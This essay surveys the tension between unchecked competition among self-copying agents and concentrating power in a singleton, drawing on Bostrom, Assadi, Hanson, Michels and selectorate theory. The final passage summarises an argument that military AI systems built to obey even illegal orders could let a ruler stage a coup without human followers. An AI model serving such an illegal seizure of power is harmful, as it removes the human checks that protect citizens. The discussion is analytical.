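# The dilemma between suppressing competition and concentrating power

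## Background: competition, selection and futures nobody chose

The dilemma between suppressing competition and concentrating power is a problem in the philosophy and politics of the long-term future. If agents that copy themselves and expand compete without restraint for long enough, whatever spreads best may crowd out everything else, including most of what people value. Preventing this seems to require an authority that no rival can challenge, but a small group could seize that authority, or it could become a tyranny with nobody outside it to resist. Much of the later literature starts from Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which raised both dangers. Bostrom argued that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could keep evolution away from a bad course, but he conceded that this remedy might make an oppressive regime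 global and permanent.

### Selection

Selection is the process by which agents, institutions or values that copy themselves or expand faster make up a growing share of the whole. It needs variation (members of a population differ), copying with inheritance (new members resemble the ones they came from) and unequal growth (some kinds multiply faster than others). It does not need a planner. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) describes selection in physical terms: some processes produce more processes like themselves, some altered versions do this more efficiently, and when space or energy is scarce, the efficient versions end up with most of it.

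If two kinds grow at constant rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, the ratio between them changes by a factor of e^((*r*₁ − *r*₂)*t*) over a time *t*, so their relative shares depend only on the difference between the rates. If one kind starts at 1 percent of a population and grows by 3 percent a year while its rival grows by 2 percent, the faster-growing kind makes up half the population after about 470 years and 99 percent after another 470. The rival never shrinks, and by the time the two are equal in number, it is more than ten thousand times as numerous as it was at the start.

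Selection also acts on firms, states and cultures. A firm with a more profitable method opens more branches, and a state with a stronger army takes land, or its neighbours copy its army. Cultures differ in how many children they produce and keep. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and whose women bore nine children on average, and Tomasik mentions the Shakers, who forbade procreation. Bostrom uses "reproductive success" to cover the duplication of digital minds and the spread of forms of organisation as well as biological offspring. Copying is much less exact among firms and states than among genes, but firms and states can also imitate each other under pressure, which mostly doesn't happen with genes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe said that a more competitive group forces the others to adopt its practice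 or lose their resources to it. If they adopt it, their old way of life can disappear even though they all survive.

### Unchosen futures and eroded values

The term "evolutionary future" comes from Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It means a future in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition compares the outcome with what the dominant actors would have chosen, before the competition ran its course, if they had been able to steer. A compromise that leaves all of them partly dissatisfied is not an evolutionary future if it lies within the range they would have bargained for. An evolutionary future could still turn out well.

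Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for uncontrolled competition that continues among survivors. It therefore excludes extinction, even though a failure to cooperate could also cause that, for example through nuclear war. He also excludes competition that people set up on purpose. A country that lets firms compete for customers and politicians compete for votes does so for the results, and it can change the rules if the results change. In an evolutionary future, competition arises from uncoordinated actions and serves no coherent purpose.

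Assadi describes two ways such a future could last. Technology might stop advancing, and the practices that have the advantage at that point could then keep it indefinitely. Or competition might change what the competitors want, so that anyone who later gained the power to stop it and choose a future would already have values shaped by it.

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, uses the term "value erosion" for the loss that may follow when competition pushes people to give up things they value. He generalises the familiar worry that developers racing one another will skimp on safety. Whenever keeping something people value hurts performance in an intense contest, the contestants have a reason to give it up. Possible current examples, he suggests, are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. Dafoe (2022) adds a case from Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a hearing in Congress, where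 the prepared answer to calls for breaking up Facebook was that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies. Dafoe thinks that in the long run the process could lead to the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values. Assadi treats this as a possible existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A future that still had some value would qualify if it fell far short of what was possible.

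Dafoe considers the objection that for two centuries technology and competition have gone together with longer, freer and richer lives. He replies that the cause may have been temporary. Industrial machinery made human labour more productive, and states grew strong by having educated, free and supportive citizens. AI would remove both conditions if it replaced human labour more than it complemented it and let governments do without their citizens' support. He adds that earlier technological revolutions, such as the move to farming, did not obviously benefit the people who lived through them.

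### The spread of farming

According to Assadi, a given area of land could feed more farmers than foragers, so farming populations grew. When the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and more often ill than foragers. Jared Diamond has called the change the worst mistake our species ever made. Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because no one chose it.

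There is good evidence that farmers displaced foragers in Europe. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, fitted a mathematical model and a simulation of individuals moving over a landscape to archaeological dates and the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans. They found that farming advanced about one kilometre a year, mostly because farmers themselves spread. Foragers who learned farming from their neighbours contributed very little. Fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any given year, and the two groups had few children together. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Modern and Ancient Genomes Reveal Neolithic Paternal Expansions*, report a comparable movement of farmers from China into mainland Southeast Asia. Neither study establishes how much fighting took place. LaPolice and colleagues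 began their mathematical model with foragers at a twentieth of the farmers' density, and with that advantage farmers could take over a region by numbers alone.

The evidence on health is more mixed. Archaeologists often use adult height as a sign of childhood nutrition and disease. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, a review from 2020, cites 14 analyses from several continents in which height fell with the move to farming, but it also lists regions where height stayed level or rose. In *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023) measured skeletons from the central Mediterranean covering 30,000 years. Height there had been drifting down since long before farming. The decline steepened about 9,000 years ago, farming arrived about 8,100 years ago, and height reached its lowest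 point about 6,500 years ago before slowly rising again. If those dates are right, farming cannot explain the whole decline, though it may well have deepened it.

Some households probably did choose farming. Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, argues that sharper seasons led foragers to settle down and store food for the lean months, and that settled life then made agriculture easy to invent. If he is right, the first farmers had a sensible reason to farm, since a poorer diet may be worth accepting to avoid starving in winter. LaPolice and colleagues likewise note that foragers in Anatolia took up farming where they already lived. But no household chose a continent of farmers, and the foragers in the path of the expansion mostly had no say in it. The spread of farming is therefore a sound example of one way of life outgrowing another, and it harmed health in many places. It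 is much weaker evidence that the outcome was bad overall, because it also led to permanent settlements and most of what people later built on them.

### Minds without anyone home, and work without end

Bostrom's two scenarios concern competitors that, unlike farmers, might not remain people. Both involve "uploads", minds that run on a computer after a machine has scanned a human brain in fine detail.

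In Bostrom's scenario of the mindless outsourcers, engineers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of others. An upload then has little reason to be good at arithmetic when it can rent an arithmetic module, or to find its own words or run its own affairs when specialists do both better. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, so there is pressure to standardise. Some uploads prefer to do things for themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose ground. The result may be a highly sophisticated economy that contains no conscious beings. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody is left to benefit from the wealth, not because machines have replaced biological humans.

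He admits that we might avoid this outcome if the most efficient bundle of abilities turned out to be about the size of a human mind, perhaps because a mathematics module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. He sees no reason to be confident of this, since human minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology.

In the other scenario the workers stay conscious, but all they do is work. Humour, friendship, art, sport and parenting helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. They might not help uploads, and the fittest life might consist of drudgery aimed at "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a way to show fitness, like the peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can sustain. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, but uploads reproduce by copying. Display is also unnecessary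 if an auditor can inspect a mind directly. And some displays have little worth in themselves; he cites the Kwakiutl chiefs who competed by destroying their own goods.

Bostrom calls the losers in these stories "eudaemonic agents": agents that keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake, even at a competitive cost. They could lose in two ways. Their rivals might gradually take what they have until they die out, as usually happens when one organism outcompetes another. Or they might live on, perhaps in undiminished numbers and with their property intact, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth dwindles toward nothing. Bostrom counts even this second outcome as a disaster, though it might be tolerable for the survivors, because nearly all the matter and energy that could have supported lives worth living would go to something else. Most important here are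 the resources of space that nobody owns yet (Hanson has modelled the race for those). How much weight to give this depends on whether good lives that never happen are a loss; if they are not, the main concern is expropriation.

Bostrom uses the two scenarios to challenge the assumption that, because evolution produced us, it will keep producing things we would approve of. He does not predict either scenario.

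### Why digital copying could make selection fast

Selection on human beings is slow, and people currently have a good deal of slack. They do not try to maximise their descendants; Bostrom points out that a man who did would do best to donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Average income is far above subsistence, so a society can keep practices that put it at a disadvantage. Assadi suggests that technology also changes too quickly for selection on institutions to finish at any one technological level. Hanson calls such a period the "dream time". It could end through slower growth, or much sooner through copying.

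A human child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity, while an upload's copy is an adult with all its skills from the first moment. Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of an upload population at days or less, so small differences in growth rate could quickly change a population's makeup. In the earlier illustration, a rare kind took 470 years to reach half the population. If one lineage doubles every ten days and its rival every eleven, the same shift takes about two years. No population could grow that fast for two years, since it would have to multiply about 10²² times. Bostrom also argues that an economy cannot keep pace with unrestricted copying, so income per mind would fall toward the cost of running one, and a welfare scheme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Even settling space at the speed of light would not help, because it adds resources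 only polynomially while copying can be exponential. Minds would be left competing for hardware, with nothing to spare for a hobby. Owners could also edit digital minds to suit their work, and Assadi imagines edits that make them focus better, enjoy the work more or fear failure more.

Some writers doubt that such a future would be bad. Hanson, an economist, described an economy of copied minds in *The Age of Em* (2016) and takes a fairly favourable view of their lives. Bryan Caplan and Scott Alexander have disputed that view. Assadi leaves the question open, but notes that selective fitness and moral desirability are different properties and that it would be strange if they matched perfectly.

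If the danger is real, how hard it is to avert depends partly on the kind of competition involved. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two kinds in a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. Some competition, such as an arms race, leaves every party worse off than an available alternative, so everyone has a reason to want an agreement, even if it is difficult to reach. But some competitors might want only to grow, and they would have no reason to sign one. Somebody would have to restrain them, and Assadi warns that a government strong enough to restrain everyone raises the risk of a tyranny over everyone.

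## Why limiting selection seems to require a single authority

*The Future of Human Evolution* contains the best-known argument that this restraint has to come from a singleton. Bostrom did not number its steps, but one can set them out as follows:

1. Unrestrained competition may favour agents that lack most of what makes a life worth having.
2. There are two remedies: stop such agents from arising, or change what competition rewards so that they do not gain by being what they are.
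3. Stopping them from arising will not work on its own.
4. A free market will not change the rewards by enough.
5. Some authority must therefore change the rewards through taxes, subsidies and bans, and these policies slow its own growth.
6. An authority that bears this cost while independent rivals do not will lose ground to them.
7. So the remedy lasts only where there are no independent rivals, which means only under a singleton.

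The conclusion is only that a singleton is necessary for limiting selection. A singleton could still steer evolution badly or not at all. Assadi likewise thinks a world government would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but would not guarantee it.

### Stopping unwanted variants from arising

If every agent cared about more than growth and copied itself exactly, there would be no faster-growing agents that cared about less for selection to favour. Living things cannot copy themselves exactly, because their genes pick up errors in each generation. Computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the differences, so accidental mutation among digital minds could be extremely rare.

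Bostrom nevertheless thinks this remedy would fail by itself. People can make new kinds of agent on purpose, for profit, out of ideology or because they misjudge the result. The existing population also varies, so selection can enlarge a fast-growing group without any new mutations, as happened with the Hutterites, who had high birth rates. And a ban that works almost everywhere only delays the outcome. An upload that doubled every ten days could in principle have a billion copies after 300 days, if it found hardware for them. The ban would have to hold in every jurisdiction at once, so relying on it assumes an authority with worldwide reach.

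### Why a market would not be enough

The other remedy is to accept that unwanted variants will appear but keep them from prospering. Bostrom describes this as changing the fitness function, the relation between an agent's traits and how well it reproduces. A government might tax agents that do nothing but copy themselves, subsidise activities that people value for their own sake, and forbid anyone to create minds they cannot support.

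Markets already support some activities that don't increase production. For example, people who love music pay musicians, who can therefore make a living. If eudaemonic agents held most of the world's wealth, their spending would support others like them. Bostrom gives three reasons not to count on this.

Property rights are imperfect. Owners keep their wealth only while others cannot take it by force, fraud or a change in the law, and agents who put everything into growth will eventually have more means to take it.

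Values also change. Owners, their heirs or their copies may come to want other things. If, for example, 1 percent of the remaining eudaemonic wealth passed every decade to owners who care only about growth, and none ever passed back, about 60 percent would be left after 500 years and less than 1 percent after 5,000.

Another problem is that a future full of worthwhile lives is a public good on an enormous scale, something people enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. An agent that wants such a future gets it if the others pay, and its own contribution makes almost no difference. Each agent is therefore tempted to let the others pay, so together they spend less than all of them would like. States usually solve this kind of problem with compulsory taxes, which is why Bostrom turns from the market to government.

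### Selection returns one level up

Suppose a state levies the taxes. It can decide which behavior is profitable within its borders, but it also competes with other states. Those without the scheme grow faster, attract the agents it has discouraged, and may eventually become strong enough to impose terms on it. By ending selection among its inhabitants, the state has left itself vulnerable to selection among states. A regional alliance would face the same problem from other alliances.

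This is the central step in the argument, and it applies only when a society wants to keep something that puts it at a disadvantage against its rivals. If Dafoe is right that industrial states grew strong by having educated and free citizens, no world authority had to make them educate people, because competition already gave each state a reason to do so.

A simple illustration, not a forecast, shows how quickly a bloc that restrains itself could lose ground. Two blocs begin with equal output, but the restrained one grows at 4 percent a year and the other at 5 percent. After *t* years, the restrained bloc's share of total output is 1 / (1 + (1.05/1.04)^*t*).

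| Years | Restrained bloc's share | Its output, as a multiple of the start | Rival's output, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 38% | 7 | 11 |
| 100 | 28% | 51 | 132 |
| 200 | 13% | 2,550 | 17,300 |
| 500 | 0.8% | 330 million | 39 billion |

Reducing how much the restraint slows growth only delays the decline. If the restrained party grew at 4.9 percent a year and its rival still grew at 5 percent, the restrained party's share would fall to 28 percent after about a thousand years instead of a hundred.

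### Whether the rates would stay constant

The last row of the table only shows what constant growth rates imply, and is not physically credible for two economies on one planet. Real growth rates change, and the result depends heavily on how they change.

How much a bloc loses by restraining itself depends heavily on whether restraint lowers its growth or only its level of output. If it gives up a fifth of its output once, and afterwards grows as fast as its rival, its share of their combined output drops from 50 to 44 percent and stays there. A society that spends part of its income on music and parenting might be in this position, provided it cuts other consumption to do so. It falls steadily behind only if it cuts investment instead.

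*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a case in which falling behind would matter more. If machines can do all the work, output can buy more labour, which makes more output, so growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. In the paper's simplest model, output follows *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* a constant, and the growth rate is proportional to current size. If two blocs start at 100 and 80, the smaller one has grown only fivefold when the larger one's output reaches infinity in the formula. Physical limits would take effect long before that, but by then the leader could already be producing more than 99 percent of the world's output. In such a world, a single costly decision could have the same effect that takes five centuries in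 the table.

Accelerating growth can also favour the restrained side, if it is large enough. In the same model, suppose the restrained bloc starts with 60 percent of output and its policies lower its *k* by a fifth. It still grows faster than its rival, since 0.8 × 60 is more than 40, and its lead widens every year. But this eventually leaves everyone else economically negligible, which would put the restrained bloc in a good position to become a singleton itself.

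Forethought also gives reasons to expect smaller gaps. Countries trade, so the relevant units are trading blocs, and no country with less than half of world output could outgrow the rest if the others traded among themselves. Lagging countries can copy technology that cost the leader a great deal to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. A leader could try to prevent this, but its own companies would want to sell abroad, and its rivals could take apart any robot or chip they obtained. Forethought regards this as its greatest uncertainty. It tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI probably could outgrow the world, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Copying would also help a restrained bloc, provided it copies better machinery and not the practices it set out to avoid.

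Forethought also raises a worry about selection returning at a higher level. If a hundred people have equal shares of the economy, fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine. Then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on. People who saw this coming might prefer an arrangement under which no faction outgrows the rest, but they would need a way to enforce it. Forethought observes that a single country has one, because its government can stop part of the country from breaking away.

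### When a smaller share does no harm

The two-bloc illustration also assumes that a bloc's share of output matters. Share matters if the blocs are bidding for things that neither owns yet, or if the richer bloc can take what the poorer one has. Otherwise a falling share may not harm people in the restrained bloc, who are fifty times richer after a century. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul.

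The restrained bloc's decline may even reverse if holdings are secure and finite. Suppose each bloc owns half the world's resources, neither can take the other's, and each half can support at most a thousand times the output it started with. The rival, growing at 5 percent a year, reaches its ceiling after about 142 years, when the restrained bloc's share has fallen to about 20 percent. The rival then stops growing, and about 35 years later the restrained bloc reaches its own ceiling and regains half of the total. This recovery depends on whether the restrained bloc could hold its territory through those decades beside a neighbour up to four times its size.

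The numbered argument has a gap. Premise 2 lists only two remedies, but a society could also be secure enough that its competitors' actions do not matter. Assadi includes this among three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. The others are a world government and "strong multilateral coordination", in which independent actors jointly prevent a practice that none of them wants but each would otherwise have to adopt. His example of security without either is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. They kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. Better ships eventually ended this security. Whether future technology will make defence this strong is a question for the defenders of pluralism. Bostrom's central step requires that it will not, or at least that some valuable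 resources will remain unowned.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the fullest definition of a singleton. Bostrom defines it as a single agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

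Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a worldwide dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. The 2004 paper also lists a stable alliance of leading powers. A singleton might even form without anyone setting it up, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, because Bostrom is willing to call those values and the cultures that hold them an "agency".

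Bostrom's most abstract case is a self-enforcing moral code, under which followers must treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Outsiders lose more as the code spreads, until joining is in their own interest. Suppose following the code costs 1 percent of a member's income, and preferential treatment is worth 5 percent when everybody follows it and proportionally less when fewer do. Joining is then worthwhile once more than one agent in five follows the code. The mechanism works only if followers can tell who keeps the code. Bostrom makes this a condition, and also requires the code to prescribe enough to produce coordinated action across the world.

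A world government is therefore only one kind of singleton. Assadi adapts Max Weber's account of the state to define a world government as whatever successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical violence over all of human civilisation. A self-enforcing moral code could be a singleton without any such monopoly. Bostrom does not count a government of the Earth as a singleton if it has independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. Selection could then return again between these separate powers. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with observing that the same problem will come up every time civilisations from two planets meet.

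A singleton exists only when rivals can no longer arise, so a hegemon, a state much stronger than any other, is not one either. By the figures Assadi uses, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent and made it a leading military power, but Britain could not keep Germany and the United States from overtaking it. A hegemon may be able to impose burdensome rules on weaker states for a while, but it is still competing and has to worry about how much its own restraint will weaken it. Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could achieve complete world domination. A government might decline that opportunity or use it badly, in which case rivals could still arise.

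Even if limiting selection requires a singleton, one may never form. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international institutions. Assadi notes the same trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. He adds that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life. A singleton meant to control evolution would have to last for as long as competition would resume without it, which could be as long as there is anyone to compete.

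### Whether the conclusion is true by definition

Bostrom writes that all possible singletons share one essential property, "the ability to solve global coordination problems", and he lists avoiding bad evolutionary paths among those problems. The claim that only a singleton could control evolution may therefore be true by definition, since a treaty that failed would not be a singleton and a defender of the claim could count any successful treaty as one.

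The claim that limiting selection requires a single authority is not quite true by definition. A world of independent territories, each unable to conquer the others, has no single authority on any reading, and if such a world could escape the pressure of selection, the claim would be false. Whether competition creates a problem that the competitors must solve together therefore depends on facts about defence, resources and growth. If it does, the rest of the claim follows almost entirely from what Bostrom means by "singleton".

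The claim would be more informative if it used his formal definition of a singleton. Ten powers might jointly limit how fast anyone may copy digital minds, and inspect and punish one another effectively, while each sets its own taxes and they still quarrel over borders. They would have dealt with the most dangerous form of selection, but they would not be a singleton in the strict sense, because nothing among them controls taxation or territory. The claim that only a singleton would do then means that the ten powers must fail or merge further. Perhaps they must, since a power that could not cheat on copying might look for an advantage elsewhere, and the others might have to extend the agreement to one activity after another until it covered nearly everything. That suspicion is reasonable, but it needs an argument about how such agreements behave, which the seven premises do not contain.

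An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses a different standard of unity. Under this standard, a singleton need not be a world government, but humanity must "behave roughly like a coherent agent". The ten powers would probably not meet this standard either, because they agree about one danger and otherwise pursue separate ends.

Assadi avoids much of the difficulty by distinguishing world government from strong coordination, although he admits that the line between them is blurred. He is not sure, for example, whether the United States was one state or several from 1781 to 1789, when the Articles of Confederation loosely joined the former colonies. He concludes, more modestly than Bostrom, that it is hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if it had no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defensive advantage.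 If the absence of all three would make such a future certain, its probability is at least the probability that all three will be absent. Someone who gave each a 50% chance of being absent, given the absence of those before it, would have to put the risk at at least one in eight, leaving aside extinction and a seizure of power by AI systems.

Assadi's version of the conclusion is better because it leaves open what kind of arrangement would limit selection. This matters when weighing the danger of concentrated power. Bostrom's argument, as far as it succeeds, shows a need for coordination that nobody can break, which a moral code or an alliance could in principle supply. The familiar fears about world rule mostly concern a central authority, a singleton that works through identifiable rulers, officials or machines. Unlike a moral code, a central authority can be seized and has to be passed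 on to successors. It is also the form that people would find easiest to build on purpose.

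## How a central authority drifts, decays or is captured

A central authority founded to limit selection could go wrong without anyone defeating it. Its aims can drift, changing over time without anyone intending it. It can decay, keeping its aims but getting worse at achieving them. Or a narrow group can capture it and use it for their own ends. History has many examples of all three, but they come from authorities that had rivals.

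### Drift

Someone has to decide what a founding document means in cases the founders did not foresee, and the next interpreter starts from that decision. Francis of Assisi's Rule of 1223 forbade his friars to own anything or accept money, and his Testament told them not to add interpretations to it. In 1230, four years after his death, the friars asked Pope Gregory IX, who had been his friend, what the Rule required. Gregory answered that the Testament did not bind them and that an agent could handle money for their needs. In 1245 Innocent IV took formal ownership of the friars' goods, which let them use houses and books that legally belonged to the papacy. In 1318 four friars who insisted on a stricter reading of poverty were burned at the stake in Marseille. Most of these steps met a practical need of an order that had grown from a dozen men to many thousands.

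Officials' ambition can also cause drift. An authority that ends competition among states or companies still has competition for its own posts, which favors whatever traits win promotion, whether or not they serve the mandate. Suppose one official in ten would bend the mandate to get promoted, and that these officials are twice as likely as the others to get each promotion. The ratio of these officials to the others would start at 1 to 9 and double with each promotion. After five promotions it would be 32 to 9, so they would make up 78 percent of the people at the top.

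Stalin's capture of the Soviet Communist Party began with the party's own selection of officials. He became General Secretary in 1922, when his colleagues regarded the post as administrative. The position gave him influence over appointments, and the officials he promoted supported him at party congresses. By the end of 1929 he had removed every serious rival.

Selection for office can also favour good qualities, if voters or examiners reward honesty. Some drift is welcome too. Judges in many countries have read old guarantees of equality more broadly than their drafters intended, and few people would want to reverse all of that. But harmful drift is hard to notice from inside, and the subjects of a world authority would have no other government to compare it with.

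### Decay without rivals

The best-known argument about decay is in *What Makes Stuff Rot?*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson observed that competitive fields often improve even though each competitor rises and then falls. Life as a whole spreads and diversifies while individual animals age and die, and civilisation has become more capable even as firms ossify and empires collapse. He asked whether a worldwide institution would behave like the field or like one of the competitors. It would face little threat from outside, so any pressure to improve would have to come from within. If it also repressed dissent, it might last a very long time in poor condition and hold back everything else.

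Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained why he expects decay. An owner who is willing to pay can keep a car near its original condition by replacing worn parts. But when a firm or a legal system adapts to new conditions, the changes rarely produce parts that anyone can replace later, and each adaptation makes the next one harder.

*Will World Government Rot?* applies this to global governance. Hanson granted that larger governments can suppress war, widen trade and deal with problems such as climate change, but he saw decay as another drawback to weigh against these benefits. He left open whether a very simple and modular world government could avoid decay. His case rests on analogies of varying strength.

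Evidence from firms only partly supports Hanson. He reported that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age, although older firms grow more slowly. An authority without rivals could survive slow growth that would be fatal to a firm whose rivals grow faster. States fit the analogy better. Scheffer and colleagues, in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), analysed hundreds of premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. Those states had neighbours who could exploit any weakness, so the study cannot show whether an unchallenged state would end or merely get worse.

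Hanson's example from law is the emperor Justinian, whose commissioners reorganised Roman law in the sixth century. By Justinian's own account, they reduced three million lines of legal writing to 150,000. Hanson treated this as a temporary repair. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that particular laws rot but the political system that made them need not, since the British parliament could repeal everything and start again without losing its legitimacy. Parliament does have that power, but it might not want to use it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that stable societies with unchanged boundaries accumulate organised groups that collude for their own benefit. According to a summary on the blog Isegoria, such groups also make decisions more slowly than their members would. They would have strong reasons to defend the old laws. War and conquest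 sometimes destroy these groups, but a successful singleton would prevent both.

The software analogy has met the most detailed criticism. Programmers add features in haste, parts that were once separate come to depend on one another, and eventually it is easier to start again. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire replied in 2015 that much of the internet runs on old, heavily patched programs. The Linux operating system began as a tool for one kind of personal computer and has become far more flexible since. Hanson answered in *Why Does Software Rot?* by distinguishing a system's architecture from its content, the part that people can change without disturbing the rest. He argued that Lemire's examples lasted because their architecture happened to suit a stable problem. This reply makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the same explanation can be given for any system that survives.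 It does suggest that a world authority's core task should stay much the same if the authority is to last. Limiting selection may not be such a task, since competitors who cannot gain an advantage in one way will look for another.

"Rot" also covers several things. Another reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that software often fails because its surroundings have changed while the program has not. Others cited cities and religions as institutions that last, and one suggested that dispersed institutions outlive closely managed ones. But a city can keep its name while its people, buildings and government all change, whereas a central authority has to keep doing a particular job.

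Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns came unusually close to rule without rivals. From the 1630s the shogunate kept most foreigners out, and the country fought no foreign war for over two centuries. Trade and literacy grew, but the shogunate's defences decayed. Japanese smiths had made muskets in large numbers in the sixteenth century, yet when an American squadron arrived in 1853 the government had nothing that could stop it. Within fifteen years Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains that had kept their own armies and bought modern weapons, brought the shogunate down. Both the foreign ships and the armed domains were rivals that a singleton would not have.

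Decay could therefore revive competition if the authority loses its ability to suppress rivals. If it keeps that ability but loses its others, people live under a bad government that nobody can replace. Hanson later concluded in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had missed the most worrying scenario, a world government that is competent and has bad values. Reforms that prevent decay would make such a government more dangerous.

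### Capture by the people who run it

A central authority can be captured even if it remains competent. In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, built up a corps of slave soldiers, the Mamluks, because he distrusted his other troops. The Mamluks protected the sultan from everyone else, but no other force could protect a sultan from them. He died in 1249, and the next year they killed his son and heir. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until 1517.

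The German sociologist Robert Michels described a slower process in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because their commitment to equality made them seem least likely to produce a ruling group. He argued that they did so anyway. Thousands of members cannot settle daily business together, so they appoint officials to do it. The officials become expert, control the party's funds and newspapers, and learn to manage meetings. Most members are busy and grateful that someone else does the work. The officials also come to depend on their posts for income and standing, and begin to protect the organisation at the expense of its aims. Michels thought this would happen in any organisation, and called it the iron law of oligarchy.

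Some good evidence supports him. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), examined 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together. As the wikis grew, they tended to become more oligarchic, with a small group of established administrators gaining influence over what newcomers could do. The administrators were unpaid, which suggests that part of the mechanism works even when leaders have no salaries to protect.

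The iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. Its officials earned little more than working printers, so they had less to lose if they were voted out. *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), by Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman, found that some Californian union branches had recovered from long domination by cautious officials. Recovery usually followed a crisis in the branch, and activists from other movements and pressure from the national union helped bring it about. A worldwide authority could copy the printers' two-party system, but it could not count on pressure from a larger body above it.

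An oligarchy may still govern well if its members need other people's support. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built selectorate theory around this idea in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate, of size *S*, is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition, of size *W*, consists of those whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. Rulers can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash, or public goods that everyone enjoys, such as clean water.

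Suppose a million dollars would buy a public good worth one dollar to each inhabitant. A ruler who needs 100 backers can give each of them 10,000 dollars instead, which they will much prefer. A ruler who needs five million voters could give each of them only 20 cents, so the public good would win more support.

Backers are more loyal when the ratio *W*/*S* is small, because one who deserts to a challenger is less likely to get a lasting place in the new coalition. If 10,000 people could fill 100 places, the chance is about one in a hundred. Backers therefore stay loyal even when the ruler pays them modestly and keeps the rest. The head of a worldwide enforcement service that needed ten thousand loyal people and could recruit them from billions would be in an excellent position to secure loyalty this way, unless elections or divided powers forced that person to seek much wider support.

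Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that governments with large coalitions supply more public goods, while leaders with small ones tend to last longer. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) argued that the statistical method behind these findings wrongly left out other features of democracy, and that many of the results disappeared when they put these back. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues published new tests the same year that still favoured coalition size. The dispute is hard to settle because they infer coalition size from such things as how openly a country recruits its leaders, which scholars also use to measure democracy. Singapore also fits the theory awkwardly, since one party has long dominated it while providing excellent public services. The theory gives a plausible account of incentives, but it does not reliably predict how a particular small elite will behave.

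### Rulers who no longer need followers

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce something to tax. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. In a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could remove this check. Automation would shrink what selectorate theory calls the winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, toward the ruler alone.

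A head of state could seize power openly by having military AI systems built to follow his orders, even illegal ones, and later using them against the legislature. Armed forces may be cautious about such systems, but they could rush to adopt them if they fear a foreign rival.

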